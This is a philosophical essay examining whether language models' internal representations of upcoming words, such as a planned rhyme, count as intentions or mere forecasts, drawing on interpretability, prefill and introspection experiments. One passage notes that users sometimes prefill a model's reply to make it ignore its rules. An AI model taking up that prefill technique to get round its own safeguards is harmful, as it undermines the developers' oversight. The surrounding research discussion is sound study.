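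Kim and Lee then invented 500 words that existed only as lists of numbers inside the models, and varied how far each lay along this direction. The models translated a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …", with the invented word at the end. They preferred "a" when the word had a consonant-like value and "an" when it had a vowel-like one, though the preference for "an" was weaker. Because the words were new, the models could not have memorised their articles and so applied something like a general rule about sound. Kim and Lee describe the models as forecasting the next word and using its sound to choose the article.

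This rules out the simplest version of the co-occurrence explanation, but a forecast that guides the article may still not be an intention. A waiter who expects a customer to order fish may lay out a fish knife, but he doesn't do it to make her order fish. Likewise, the model may write "an" because "elephant" is likely to come next, without writing it in order to reach "elephant". Changing the represented noun would change the article whether the model was forecasting the noun or intending it.

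We could learn more by blocking the usual route to the word and seeing whether the model finds another. Someone who wants to say "accountant" but has already said "a" can say "a qualified accountant". Hanna and Ameisen ran a version of this test by giving their models the wrong article. In 30 to 40 per cent of cases, the best models still wrote the expected noun immediately afterwards, producing phrases like "a accountant". In the counting task, small models given the wrong verb kept the right number, even though the result was ungrammatical, while the 14B and 32B models often changed the number to agree with the verb.

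Neither response amounts to finding another means. But the test on articles counted only whether the next token matched the expected noun, so it would have scored "a qualified accountant" as a failure. People don't usually reason about articles either. A speaker's choice of "an" is probably more like the way a hand takes the shape of a mug while reaching for it, which Butterfill and Sinigaglia distinguish from practical reasoning. A better test of means-end reasoning would count repairs like "a qualified accountant" as successes and measure whether models make them more often when they represent "accountant" strongly.

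## What the representation is for, and what counts as a mistake

If the waiter expects his customer to order fish and she orders steak, the mistake is in his expectation, not her order. If a poet has settled on "rabbit" but absent-mindedly writes "habit", the mistake is in what the poet wrote. To apply direction of fit to a language model, we need to know what its representation of a future word is for, and whether the representation or the written word is mistaken when the two differ.

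### Two meanings of "function"

In 1975, the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a component's function is whatever it contributes to some ability of the system that contains it. The heart's function is to pump because pumping is how it contributes to the body's ability to circulate blood. Functions of this kind, called causal-role functions, depend on which ability we want to explain. If we are explaining how a doctor diagnoses patients with a stethoscope, making a thumping noise is also one of the heart's functions.

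Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan defined function by history instead. Hearts exist today because they pumped blood in the ancestors of the animals that have them, whereas the noise they made did nothing to help those ancestors survive. A thing's proper function, in Millikan's term, is what it was selected for. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the proper function of pumping, which is why we can say it is failing. Cummins's definition provides no standard for failure, because under it a heart that doesn't pump makes a different contribution, or none.

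In the rhyme interventions, suppressing the "rabbit" state in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the ending, so contributing to the ending is one of that state's causal-role functions. But many things cause outcomes without representing them. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, gives the example of a spinal nerve cell that makes a muscle contract when it fires. She calls such a state a "trigger" and denies that it represents the command to contract. She argues that a state represents an outcome as something to be brought about only if it can contribute to that outcome through different behaviours as conditions vary.

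A feature that only raises the probability of "habit" at the last step, as in Gemma-2-2B, looks like a trigger. The "rabbit" state at Claude's line break comes closer to what Ward requires, because inserting it into different poems usually led to the same ending through different lines. This shows what the state can do, but we still need a reason to say it is supposed to do that.

### What training selects for

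Proper functions would supply that reason if training selected the state for directing what the model writes. The philosopher Iwan Williams, who studies whether language models have intention-like states, explains in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams* why this is uncertain. Developers first train a model on text that other people have written, a stage called pretraining. If x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of such a text, training adjusts the network to reduce

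L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum is small when the network gave a high probability to each token the author wrote. Suppose a human poet's couplet ends in "rabbit". If a state at the line break that represents "rabbit" improves the network's prediction of the last word, training strengthens that state. But the poet's line ends in "rabbit" whatever the network predicts. The state never causes the word to appear in pretraining, so pretraining can't select it for doing so. If the state acquires a proper function at this stage, that function is to predict the word.

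Once someone connects the network to a sampler, the same state can direct what the model writes. Williams suggests that this may be a convenient side effect of a state that was useful for prediction. Feathers may have a similar history. They probably kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly, and supporting flight became one of their functions only when flying helped the animals survive.

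Later training could do the same for "rabbit". In reinforcement learning, the model writes a text y in response to a prompt x, and a scoring procedure gives the text a reward R(y). In the simplest version, training changes the network's parameters θ in proportion to

R(y) · Σₜ ∇_θ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A high reward makes every token the model wrote more likely in the same circumstances. If a "rabbit" state leads the model to write a rhyming couplet, and the couplet scores well because it rhymes, training can strengthen the state for that effect. The state would then have been selected for directing what the model writes.

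Training wouldn't need to reward "rabbit" in particular for the representation of "rabbit" to have a function. When a honeybee finds nectar, her dance directs other bees to it. Evolution selected the general system of dancing, and a single dance can direct bees to a meadow that no bee had visited before she found it. In the same way, training could select a general procedure of representing a rhyme word and writing towards it, and each representation would get its function from that procedure.

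Williams concludes that some language models may have states whose proper function is to direct, while others have states that merely play that causal role. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train its Claude models, so the "rabbit" state may belong to the first group. But the couplet experiments don't show whether reinforcement learning produced or strengthened it. Comparing the same model before and after that stage would be more informative.

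*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a comparison of this sort for a related ability. It measures entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when a few tokens get most of it. Chat models had lower entropy when processing their own writing than when processing another model's. This difference was practically absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in models with about 70 billion.

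They then looked at OLMo-3 32B, an open model whose developers have released versions from successive training stages. After pretraining, the model treated its own text and other models' text alike. In the next stage, the model learned to imitate example replies, and the difference appeared, but only for text in the position of the assistant's reply. Training on preferences between pairs of replies extended the difference to other positions, and reinforcement learning increased it further.

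Asvin G. and Lindsey were surprised that the difference appeared before the model had trained on its own output. They suggest that the selection of training texts, or training only on the assistant's side of the conversation, may matter more. This weakens one reason for drawing a sharp line at reinforcement learning, since a model can become sensitive to its own writing without it. Someone who favours proper functions could reply that this sensitivity begins as a side effect. But then models trained with and without reinforcement learning may behave very similarly, and the difference in function would lie only in their training history.

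### Reading a line and writing one

Williams also points out that the same state may describe the upcoming word when the model is reading and direct the model's choice of word when it is writing. If a user pastes in a poem for the model to summarise, the model processes all of it before it writes anything, so a "rabbit" state at a line break can't affect how the poet's next line ends.

In the carrot couplet, the line break is part of both reading and writing. The network has just processed the first line, and the same pass that computes the state at the line break also computes the probabilities for the next word, "His". A state can therefore begin as part of reading and then direct writing, as the detective's advance list would if the man found it and shopped from it.

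There is a problem with distinguishing intentions from predictions only by whether a sampler is connected. A woman whose arm is suddenly paralysed can still intend to raise it, so an intention doesn't become a prediction just because it has lost its effect. We would have a better reason to call a model's state directive if the network itself processed text differently when writing it than when reading it.

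There is some evidence that chat models process their own text differently from text written by others. Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the model and conversation format fixed and changed only whether the assistant's replies came from that model or another one. The patterns that represented the model's uncertainty and its surprise at each new token were almost unrelated in the two cases. These patterns don't represent future words, so a more direct test would compare a "rabbit" state while the model reads a poem with one while it writes a poem, and check whether later layers use them differently.

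A state could also describe and direct at the same time, since, as Ward notes, carrying information about the world doesn't rule out shaping behaviour. Millikan called such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations. The bee's dance, for example, indicates where the nectar is and also sends other bees there. Those bees don't first form a belief about the nectar and then combine it with a desire.

The "rabbit" state might be a pushmi-pullyu representation, which indicates how the line is likely to end and also steers it there. A cognitivist could welcome this, because on that view an intention is a belief about the future that helps make itself true. But this dual role makes errors harder to classify. When bees follow a dance to the meadow and find no nectar, the dance was wrong about the world, but if they fly somewhere else, they failed to follow it. We can tell these failures apart because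 one concerns where the nectar is and the other concerns where the bees go. In the couplet, however, the forecast and the instruction both concern which word ends the line. If it ends in "habit", the forecast is false and the instruction unfulfilled, and calling the state pushmi-pullyu doesn't determine which failure matters.

The two roles would be easier to separate if the state described something other than how the line will end. For instance, it might represent that "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and direct the model to end the line with "rabbit". If it instead represented "lettuce" as a rhyme for "grab it", it would be wrong about the rhyme even if the model went on to write "lettuce".

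### Functions that come from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that we should look at what people use a model for rather than how it was trained. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text.

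One objection is that nobody designed the model's internal states. The philosopher Hurshman has argued that parts of an opaque network can't get functions from the intentions of engineers who don't know what those parts do. The paper's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans could not have known this, but the paper argues that the minerals still had the function of forming those structures, because that is how they contributed to the Romans' purpose in making the concrete.

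If a user asks Claude for a couplet and the "rabbit" state contributes by steering the line to a rhyme, the state's function is to steer. Its function is to forecast if a scholar uses the same model to measure how predictable a poet's rhymes are, because it then contributes by forecasting. This account fits Williams's point about reading and writing. It also supplies the standard for malfunction that Cummins's definition lacks, because a state malfunctions when it fails to make its contribution to what the user wanted.

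A user who asks for a couplet normally wants a rhyme and doesn't care whether it is "rabbit" or "habit". If the model represents "rabbit" but ends the line with "habit", she still has what she asked for, and it is doubtful that anything has gone wrong. The representation's deployment function here is to secure a rhyme rather than "rabbit" in particular. But if she asks which animal has long ears and lives in a burrow, a model that represents "rabbit" and writes "habit" has made a mistake.

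The paper is about what a model's internal states represent, and deployment functions may well suit that purpose. Researchers who study these states often want to predict failures and make models more useful, and the model's present use can matter more for those goals than its past. But a standard that comes from users doesn't show that the model has aims, since a thermostat's setting also gets its function from its users. To call a representation an intention, we would want some sign that when the representation and the written word don't match, the model itself treats the mismatch as a mistake in what it wrote.

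### A word the model disowns

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with prefilling, in which someone else writes part of a model's reply and the conversation continues as if the model had written it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) gave Claude models short sentences, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked which word came to mind. Instead of letting the models answer, he filled in a randomly chosen word, such as "bread", as the reply, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The models typically replied that it was an accident.

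A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and inferring that "bread" was an unlikely reply. It could also use its earlier internal states, which might contain the reply it had been about to give. To test whether earlier states mattered, Lindsey added a pattern representing the prefilled word to the model's activations at the sentence. He obtained the pattern for "bread" by recording the model's state just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average state for 100 other words.

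With this pattern in place, the model more often said it had meant the word. It also invented a reason why the word had come to mind. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 first accepted "bread" and then backed away from its strange explanation.

Lindsey ran the test on 50 random pairs of sentence and word, at five strengths and in many layers. Another Claude model judged whether each answer accepted or disowned the word. He tested nine released models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, as well as variants trained less to refuse requests. Disowning fell most in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, but it also fell in many of the others. In Opus 4.1 the effect was strongest slightly past the middle layer.

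He also planted a random concept to test whether any disturbance would make the model accept the word, and he counted only the reduction beyond what the random concept produced. Planting the matching concept at the later question, after the prefilled word, had no similar effect. Finally, he checked whether the model could still repeat the original sentence, in case the planted pattern had overwritten what the model had read.

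These controls make it likely that the content of an earlier state influenced the answer, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that Lindsey didn't investigate the mechanism. He calls the earlier state an "intention", in quotation marks, and explains it as the model's prediction of its own output. He counts this prediction as an intention because the sampler draws from the assistant's predictions. By that definition, every model that predicts its own next word has intentions, so the experiment can't distinguish an intention from a prediction.

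### Later tests and criticism

Most of the follow-up work in 2026 concerns a related experiment from the same paper, in which a model must detect a concept that researchers have planted in its activations. Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with open models and concluded that these models can detect something unusual but often make up what it was. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect planted concepts but asks whether they represent their own states or merely react to something irregular.

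Lederman and Mahowald's criticism has less force against the prefill experiment. Planting a concept that matched the prefilled word reduced disowning more than planting a random concept did, so the content of the planted concept must have made a difference. The suggestion that the model is only reacting to an irregularity is harder to dismiss, because a random word in its own reply is an irregularity.

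*Latent Introspection* (2026) supports the more modest claim that a model can use earlier states in later reports. The experimenters planted a concept in the cache and stopped the intervention before asking the model about it. When the model had read a document explaining how it might access earlier states, it detected the planting in 39.9 per cent of cases and gave false alarms in 0.8 per cent.

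Asvin G. and Lindsey come closest to repeating the prefill experiment in an open model. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to "think of a food" and explain why it was interesting, but began its answer with "Haggis is". The model then had to report whether someone had prefilled the answer. Across five topics, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. They then replaced the cached states for the user's request with those from a request specifically for a description of haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

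The researchers could also produce the opposite error. When the model had chosen a food freely and they swapped in the states from the haggis request, it reported that its own answer had been prefilled. This worked in all eight topics they tried, although the best moment for the swap varied. It worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model must have made the comparison when it judged whether the answer had been prefilled.

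Asvin G. and Lindsey think the swapped states contain the model's intended topic. But these states come from the user's request, and a request to describe haggis contains the topic whether or not the model intends anything. After the swap, the model may only be checking whether the answer fits the question. Lindsey's original experiment is less open to this explanation, because he didn't ask for the planted word in any of his sentences.

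### Why a failed forecast could give the same answer

Even if a model compares its reply with an earlier state, that state may be a forecast rather than an intention. If Anscombe's detective had listed in advance what she expected the shopper to buy, she could notice a mismatch between her list and his purchases as easily as he could with his own shopping list.

We can construct a system that would pass Lindsey's test using only a forecast. Let p be the probability the system assigned to a word before that word appeared as its reply, and let its surprise be S = −ln p. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "bread" initially has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so S is about 9.2. Planting the concept of bread raises the probability to 1 in 5, which lowers S to about 1.6. If the system labels a word accidental when S is greater than 5 and intended otherwise, planting the concept changes its label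 for "bread" from accidental to intended.

This system would also pass the controls. A random concept wouldn't make "bread" much more probable, and a concept planted after the word had appeared would come too late to change p. The system might output "I didn't mean that", but only because people say this after they say an unexpected word.

In Llama-3.1-70B, the explicit verdict doesn't seem to depend on this kind of surprise measure. Asvin G. and Lindsey found patterns that represent how surprising each token is, then split the effect of their swap into the part along these patterns and the rest. The part along the patterns left the verdict unchanged, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. This counts against the simple rule about S, at least in that model, but a model could still compare the content of a forecast with that of the reply.

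Another problem is that the planted state didn't help produce the word, since Lindsey wrote "bread" himself. When the model says that it meant "bread", it claims responsibility for a word it didn't write. A poet may similarly think she wrote a rhyme she finds in a notebook, when she didn't, because it fits what she remembers planning. Her mistake shows that she uses her memory of the plan to judge what she wrote, and this habit would be odd if plans never guided her writing. But a model may instead have learned to disown odd replies because users sometimes prefill replies to make it ignore its rules, and Anthropic trains its models to resist this.

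### Repairing the text

A better way to distinguish a forecast from an intention is to see what happens after a mismatch. Suppose a model represents "rabbit", but "habit" appears instead, either by chance or because an experimenter inserted it. The table shows what we would expect for a forecast and for an intention if nothing else interferes.

| What to observe | The state was a forecast | The state was an intention |
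|---|---|---|
| Whether the model detects the mismatch | It can | It can |
| The state after "habit" appears | It gives way to expectations that fit "habit" | It persists while "rabbit" can still be reached |
| The text after "habit" | It continues from "habit" | It corrects "habit" or brings in "rabbit" another way |
| The same mismatch in a text that someone else is writing | The response is the same | The model has no reason to correct the text |

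Asvin G. and Lindsey's measurements after a prefill are closer to what we would expect from a forecast. When Llama's chat version had to continue from "Haggis is" after an open question about food, its entropy was higher than when the user had asked about haggis. In the version with only pretraining, entropy was lower after the open question. Becoming less certain is a sensible response to a failed prediction, but it doesn't restore the original topic. It is also compatible with an intention, because people often hesitate when something interrupts them.

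Repair would be better evidence. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that the recent models they tested often return to the answer they would normally give without reporting that someone had tampered with their reply, so a model can correct course without disowning a word.

A model that only predicts text might also repair a slip, because it may have learned that people correct themselves. After "I'll have the tea, I mean", any good predictor will expect another drink. An experimenter could therefore plant different words before the same prefilled word and see whether the model corrects to the planted word each time. She should also put the same slip in the user's text and check whether the model leaves it alone unless asked. If the model restored the planted word only in its own writing, and found another way to do so when she blocked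 the obvious one, we would have good evidence that it treats the written word as the mistake.

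## Whether anything is settled before a word is sampled

When a poet changes "habit" to "rabbit", she is correcting a mistake only if she had settled on "rabbit" before she wrote "habit". If she was still weighing both words, "habit" was just the one she ended up with. We therefore need to know whether the model's state at the line break already selects one word.

In his AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview, Iwan Williams distinguishes two parts of commitment, settling a question and keeping to the answer. A person can have either without the other. A man who picks a new holiday destination every morning settles the question each time but doesn't keep to his answer. His sister, who has been torn between Denmark and Thailand for a year, is in a stable state of mind but hasn't settled the question.

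### Choice with commitment

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque made this idea precise in 1990. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, describe how committed an agent is by stating when it can drop a goal. Michael Wooldridge's summary of their theory, *Cohen and Levesque* (1994), sets out its central notion, the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that p if it meets two conditions:

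1. It has the goal that p will eventually be true, and it believes that p is not true now.
2. It does not drop this goal before it believes either that p has come true or that p never will.

To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of doing it while believing, just beforehand, that one is about to do it. The belief requirement excludes lucky accidents. If a poet means to write "habit" but her pen slips and she writes "rabbit", she hasn't carried out an earlier intention to write "rabbit".

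Wooldridge also lists seven properties that Cohen and Levesque, following Bratman, expect of intentions. One is that agents track whether their intentions succeed and tend to try again if they fail. The couplet experiments don't test this, because they change the represented word and measure the effect on the ending, without putting an obstacle in the way.

The second condition lets an agent drop a goal only after achieving it or when success seems impossible. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call such an agent "fanatically committed". They contrast this with relativized commitment, which an agent can also drop under other specified conditions. A fanatically committed poet would keep working towards "rabbit" even after her editor cancelled the poem. Relativized commitment is the fairer standard for a language model. The model should drop "rabbit"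 if the user interrupts to ask for a poem about trains, but not merely because the sampler has drawn a word that makes "habit" a little easier to reach.

Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of beliefs and goals, which are no easier to identify in a language model than intentions are. Bridewell adds that a logic can capture some features of intention and still leave out much of what people expect of someone who intends something. But even if we doubt that the model has beliefs, we can still check the second condition by looking at what makes the state change.

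### Two words at once

Williams doubts that the state in the carrot couplet commits the model to anything. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active together at the line break, and he thinks both influence the ending and the words before it. The same first line can also lead to different endings. He imagines ten runs, seven ending in "rabbit" and the rest in some other rhyme. An intention would settle the ending, whereas this state only makes some endings more likely than others.

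Williams accepts that researchers may still find another representation that does settle the matter. But he suspects the problem is more general, because these networks always have many features active at once, and biasing the output is good enough for the tasks they have to perform.

The presence of both words is weak evidence that the model hasn't settled on one. A poet who has settled on "rabbit" may keep "habit" in mind in case the line goes wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and the line ended in "habit", the model may have been using a fallback. We could test this by suppressing "habit" instead, over many runs with random sampling. If the two words were competing, "rabbit" should become more common. If "habit" was only a fallback, "rabbit" should be about as common as before, and the remaining lines should end in something else.

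The variation between runs is a better argument, but Williams offers the figure of seven in ten as an illustration and didn't measure it. Chance played no part in the carrot couplet. Researchers would have to measure how often the ending varies at higher temperatures for each couplet.

### What reruns can show

Where endings do vary, we can make the argument more exact. The network computes the state at the line break before the sampler draws any word of the second line. If we run the model a hundred times on the same first line, this state is the same every time, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic. The argument then has three steps:

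1. The state at the line break is the same in every rerun.
2. If that state fixed the ending, every rerun would end in the same word.
3. Some reruns end in "rabbit" and others in "habit", so the state did not fix the ending.

Everything the network has computed by the line break is the same in every run, including any features that nobody has found yet. Discovering a new feature there therefore couldn't show that the network had settled on "rabbit" in the runs that end in "rabbit" and on "habit" in the others. Either it had settled on the same word in every run, or any choice came later, after the sampler's draws had made the runs differ.

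But the argument is about fixing an outcome, and an intention doesn't have to do that. Bridewell describes a beginner at darts who intends to hit the bullseye with each of three throws, hits it with the first and misses with the other two. The player had the same intention each time but carried it out with varying success. In the same way, a state could be settled on "rabbit" in all hundred runs even if thirty of them end in another word, provided something interfered in those thirty.

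### Two ways to reach 70 per cent

Two hypothetical systems, Scales and Compass, both end their lines in "rabbit" 70 per cent of the time. At the line break, Scales represents both "rabbit" and "habit", and the first few sampled words determine which one it ends on. Compass represents only "rabbit" and works towards it throughout the line, but the sampler sometimes draws an awkward word so late that the line can no longer end well in "rabbit".

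The table gives invented figures for the two systems. In both, the sampler draws an opening that suits "rabbit" 75 per cent of the time and one that suits "habit" the other 25 per cent.

| Opening of the line | Scales then ends in "rabbit" | Compass then ends in "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|
| Suits "rabbit" (75% of runs) | 90% | 72% |
| Suits "habit" (25% of runs) | 10% | 64% |
| All runs | 70% | 70% |

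An experimenter can tell the systems apart by inserting an opening that suits "habit", such as "Stealing carrots", and letting each system continue. Counting the endings without this insertion would not distinguish them. Scales will usually end the line with "habit", as in "Stealing carrots was his daily habit". Compass will usually return to "rabbit", as in "Stealing carrots like a hungry rabbit". "Rabbit" endings fall to 10 per cent in Scales but only to 64 per cent in Compass.

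Compass behaves like Bridewell's driver, who looks for another way when the usual road is closed. It also has something like the persistence that Cohen and Levesque require, since it keeps its goal after an unhelpful word.

The systems would also differ in how they miss "rabbit". Scales writes a good line that ends in "habit" instead, while we would expect some of Compass's misses to look like failures, with a forced rhyme, no rhyme, or "rabbit" in the wrong place.

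A real experiment would need a further control, because a model might return to "rabbit" only because the first line mentions a carrot. The experimenter could first change the state at the line break to represent "green", as Lindsey and colleagues did, and then insert words that lead away from "green". If the model still returned to "green", the first line would not explain it. To be sure that the state at the line break was responsible, she would have to change the state only there, because activating "green" again at each new word would also push the model towards it.

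### Where the ending becomes settled

Even if a model behaves like Scales at the line break, it may settle on a word partway through the line. We can look for this by stopping a run after each token and resampling the rest many times. Let x be the first line and z₁, …, z_t the first t tokens of the second. The chance that the line will end in the word w is then

s_t(w) = Pr(w | x, z₁, …, z_t)

The settling point is the first position from which s_t(w) stays above a high threshold, such as 95 per cent, for one word w. Resampling from there almost always gives the same ending. The figures below are again invented.

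| Line so far | Resampled lines that end in "rabbit" |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 70% |
| His hunger was | 60% |
| His hunger was like | 85% |
| His hunger was like a starving | 96% |

In this example, the settling point comes after "starving", just before the last word. The chance of "rabbit" doesn't have to rise steadily. After "His hunger was", the line could still end with "a powerful habit", so "rabbit" is less likely than it was at the start.

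Suppose the sampler draws "like" next two-thirds of the time and "a" one-third of the time, and "rabbit" ends 85 per cent of the lines that continue with "like" and 10 per cent of those that continue with "a". Before the draw, the chance that the line ends with "rabbit" is the weighted average, ⅔ × 85 + ⅓ × 10 = 60 per cent. The chance before any draw is an average of this kind. It already takes into account everything the network will compute later, so it changes only when the sampler draws a token.

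The settling point therefore marks when the ending became predictable, not when the network made a decision. At temperature zero, the ending is predictable as soon as the first line is complete, before the network has processed that line. An outcome can be predictable without anything having decided it, as when a dropped glass is bound to hit the floor.

The words already written may also be enough to settle the upcoming word, without the earlier state. A woman who has bought a non-refundable ticket to Denmark may go there even if she no longer wants to, because the ticket has closed off her other options. "Starving" could limit the model's options in the same way, since few lines can follow it with "habit".

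In an ordinary run, we can't separate the influence of the words so far from that of the cached state at the line break, because the same text always produces the same states. Researchers have to intervene, for example by keeping the words "His hunger was like a starving" but replacing the state at the line break with one that represents another ending. If the line still ended in "rabbit", the original state would no longer be needed to produce that word.

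They could also delete the first line, as Maar and colleagues did in their tests, and have the model finish the second line without it. Given only "His hunger was like a starving", the model might well write "wolf" or "dog". In that case, the words already written in the second line would have settled that an animal comes next, but the choice of "rabbit" would still depend on information from the first line.

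Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, measures how decided a model is differently. He calls the model's whole internal state before it writes anything its "intention", including the cache and any retrieved documents. Writing then "collapses" this state into one sequence of words. His measure, "intention entropy", is the entropy of the next token.

In a small test, Vera compared a 7-billion-parameter model's direct answers to 200 school mathematics problems with the answers it reached by reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 5.5 to 53 per cent, and the entropy fell from 1.42 to 0.37 bits. But for individual problems, the entropy poorly predicted whether the answer would be right.

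A more basic problem is that next-token entropy doesn't measure commitment to an ending. If a model were evenly divided between "His" and "He" as the first word of a line, its entropy would be one bit, even if both words would certainly lead it to "rabbit". A model that was sure of "His" but undecided about the ending would have zero entropy. Vera's use of "intention", like Lindsey's in the prefill experiment, also applies to every language model, so it doesn't distinguish Scales from Compass.

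### What the temperature setting changes

Whether reruns vary depends partly on a number that the network doesn't control. If the network gives the possible next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, a sampler with temperature T uses

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose the model has reached the last word of the line and gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.7 and "habit" 0.3. At temperature 0.5, the sampler squares both probabilities to get 0.49 and 0.09, then rescales them to add up to one. At temperature 2, it takes their square roots instead of squaring them.

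| Temperature | Chance of "rabbit" | Chance of "habit" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 0.85 | about 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | about 0.60 | about 0.40 |

The network's output is the same in all four rows. If being certain to write "rabbit" is enough to commit a model to it, an engineer can create that commitment by setting the temperature to zero, without changing the network. That seems an implausible way for an intention to come about.

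The table covers only the last draw. Over a whole line, a low temperature can even favour the less common ending. Suppose a line starts with "Stealing" with probability 0.4, or with "His" or "He" with probability 0.3 each. "Stealing" always leads to "habit", and the other two always lead to "rabbit". At temperature 1, 60 per cent of lines end in "rabbit". At temperature zero, the sampler always takes "Stealing", so every line ends in "habit", even though the state at the line break favours "rabbit" overall.

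In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) concludes that the sampler's draw is not a choice at any temperature. A random draw makes the output vary, but nobody weighs the alternatives or endorses the result. This is part of his argument that language models can't be morally responsible. He thinks responsibility requires an agent to have commitments it recognises as its own and states that have meaning for the agent itself, not only for the people who interpret them.

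Keshet is right that drawing a token is not deciding, but something may still have been decided before the draw. If the network gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.999, the sampler contributes almost nothing, and we have to look at how the network arrived at that probability. Keshet would answer that the network only applies statistical patterns it has learned, but that claim is about the network rather than the sampling, so it needs a separate defence. Part of his defence is that models learn from other people's text and that sampling plays no role in training, which is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning.

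People sometimes leave a decision to chance as well. A couple who can't choose between two restaurants may agree to toss a coin and accept the result. The toss breaks the tie, but the decision stays settled because they keep to that agreement, book a table and stop discussing the other restaurant.

A language model and its sampler could divide the work in a similar way. The network might represent both endings until the sampler happens to draw "like", then build a line that leads to "rabbit". Together they would have picked an ending and kept to it, though neither would have committed to "rabbit" on its own. Andreas's experiment with articles by imaginary authors showed a somewhat similar pattern, since chance in the first few tokens set a direction that the network then followed.

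The comparison is imperfect because the couple agreed to the coin toss and can ignore the result if they don't like it. The network doesn't control whether the sampler draws at random, and it can't reject the token drawn, although it may work around it later. Someone who thinks an intention must belong to whatever makes the decision will therefore hesitate to say that the network made the choice.

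Others may reply that the commitment belongs to the whole system, not to the network alone. Users always deal with the network and sampler together, and a person's decisions may also depend on random events in her brain that she doesn't control. This reply seems reasonable for a system that returns to its original ending after the sampler picks an unhelpful word, because the network is responding to what the sampler does. It is less convincing when the ending is fixed only because someone set the temperature to zero. Even at temperature zero, we can tell the two cases apart by inserting an unhelpful word and seeing whether the system returns to its original ending.

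### Whether models can keep a secret choice

A model can write a poem without settling on a word in advance, so a lack of commitment there may only show that the model didn't need it. Some games require a player to commit in advance, including twenty questions, which Murray Shanahan and two colleagues discussed in "Role play with large language models" in 2023. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. But if the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits them equally well, whereas a person who had chosen an object would name the same one again.

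Consistent answers are therefore poor evidence that a model has made a choice, because it can produce them by checking each new answer against its earlier ones. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) describes a version of twenty questions in which a simulated player tries to catch the model in a contradiction, for instance by guessing words that its answers have already excluded. A model that contradicts itself fails the game, but avoiding contradictions doesn't show that it had chosen a word.

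Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, devised a test that doesn't depend on contradictions. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After the reply "Got it!", they asked about only one number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?", and ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers.

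If a model has picked a number before the question and answers honestly, it says yes exactly when the question names that number. The chance of a yes to "Is it 4?" is then the chance that the model picked 4. Since it must have picked one of the ten numbers, the ten chances have to add up to one:

Σᵢ Pr("yes" to i) = Σᵢ Pr(the model picked i) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. These models almost always answered no, whichever number they were asked about. Huang and colleagues suggest that their answers reflected how likely a guess is to be right, which is one in ten for any number. The models that did answer yes favoured 7, as people tend to do.

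A few sums came close to one, including 1.085 for a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and 0.98 for the small Llama-3.1-8B. A model that had picked one number would have a sum of one whatever the range, but GPT-4o's sum was 2.18 when the researchers changed the range to 1 to 3, and 0.08 when they changed it to 1 to 20. In the 1 to 3 range, GPT-4o must often have been ready to answer yes to more than one number.

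The rerun argument gives another reason to doubt that GPT-4o had picked a number. If the conversation before the question was identical in every trial, the model's state was too, and any number it held should have been the same each time. It should then have said yes to that number in nearly all trials and to the others in almost none. But it said yes to 7 in 60.5 per cent of trials and to 6 in 20 per cent.

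However, models that run on a company's servers may not repeat themselves exactly. By the temperature formula, a 20 per cent chance of yes at temperature 1 should fall to about one in a million at temperature 0.1. In 8.5 per cent of trials at that setting, Huang and colleagues still recorded a yes to 6. Something other than the last draw must have varied, such as the wording of the conversation or the probabilities that the network computed. The sums for other ranges are safer evidence because they don't depend on exact repetition.

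In a second game, Huang and colleagues asked two models to think of an object and then answer questions comparing it with others by size, length, weight, density or hardness. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o reached the limit of 250 questions without a contradiction in 13.5 per cent of trials. The researchers attribute the contradictions mainly to the lack of a stable hidden choice.

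Their control weakens this explanation. When they told GPT-4o at every step which object it was supposed to have in mind, it still contradicted itself in 79 per cent of trials. When they also supplied the correct rankings of the objects, it did so in 72.5 per cent. So most of its failures must have had some other cause, such as mistakes in comparing the objects.

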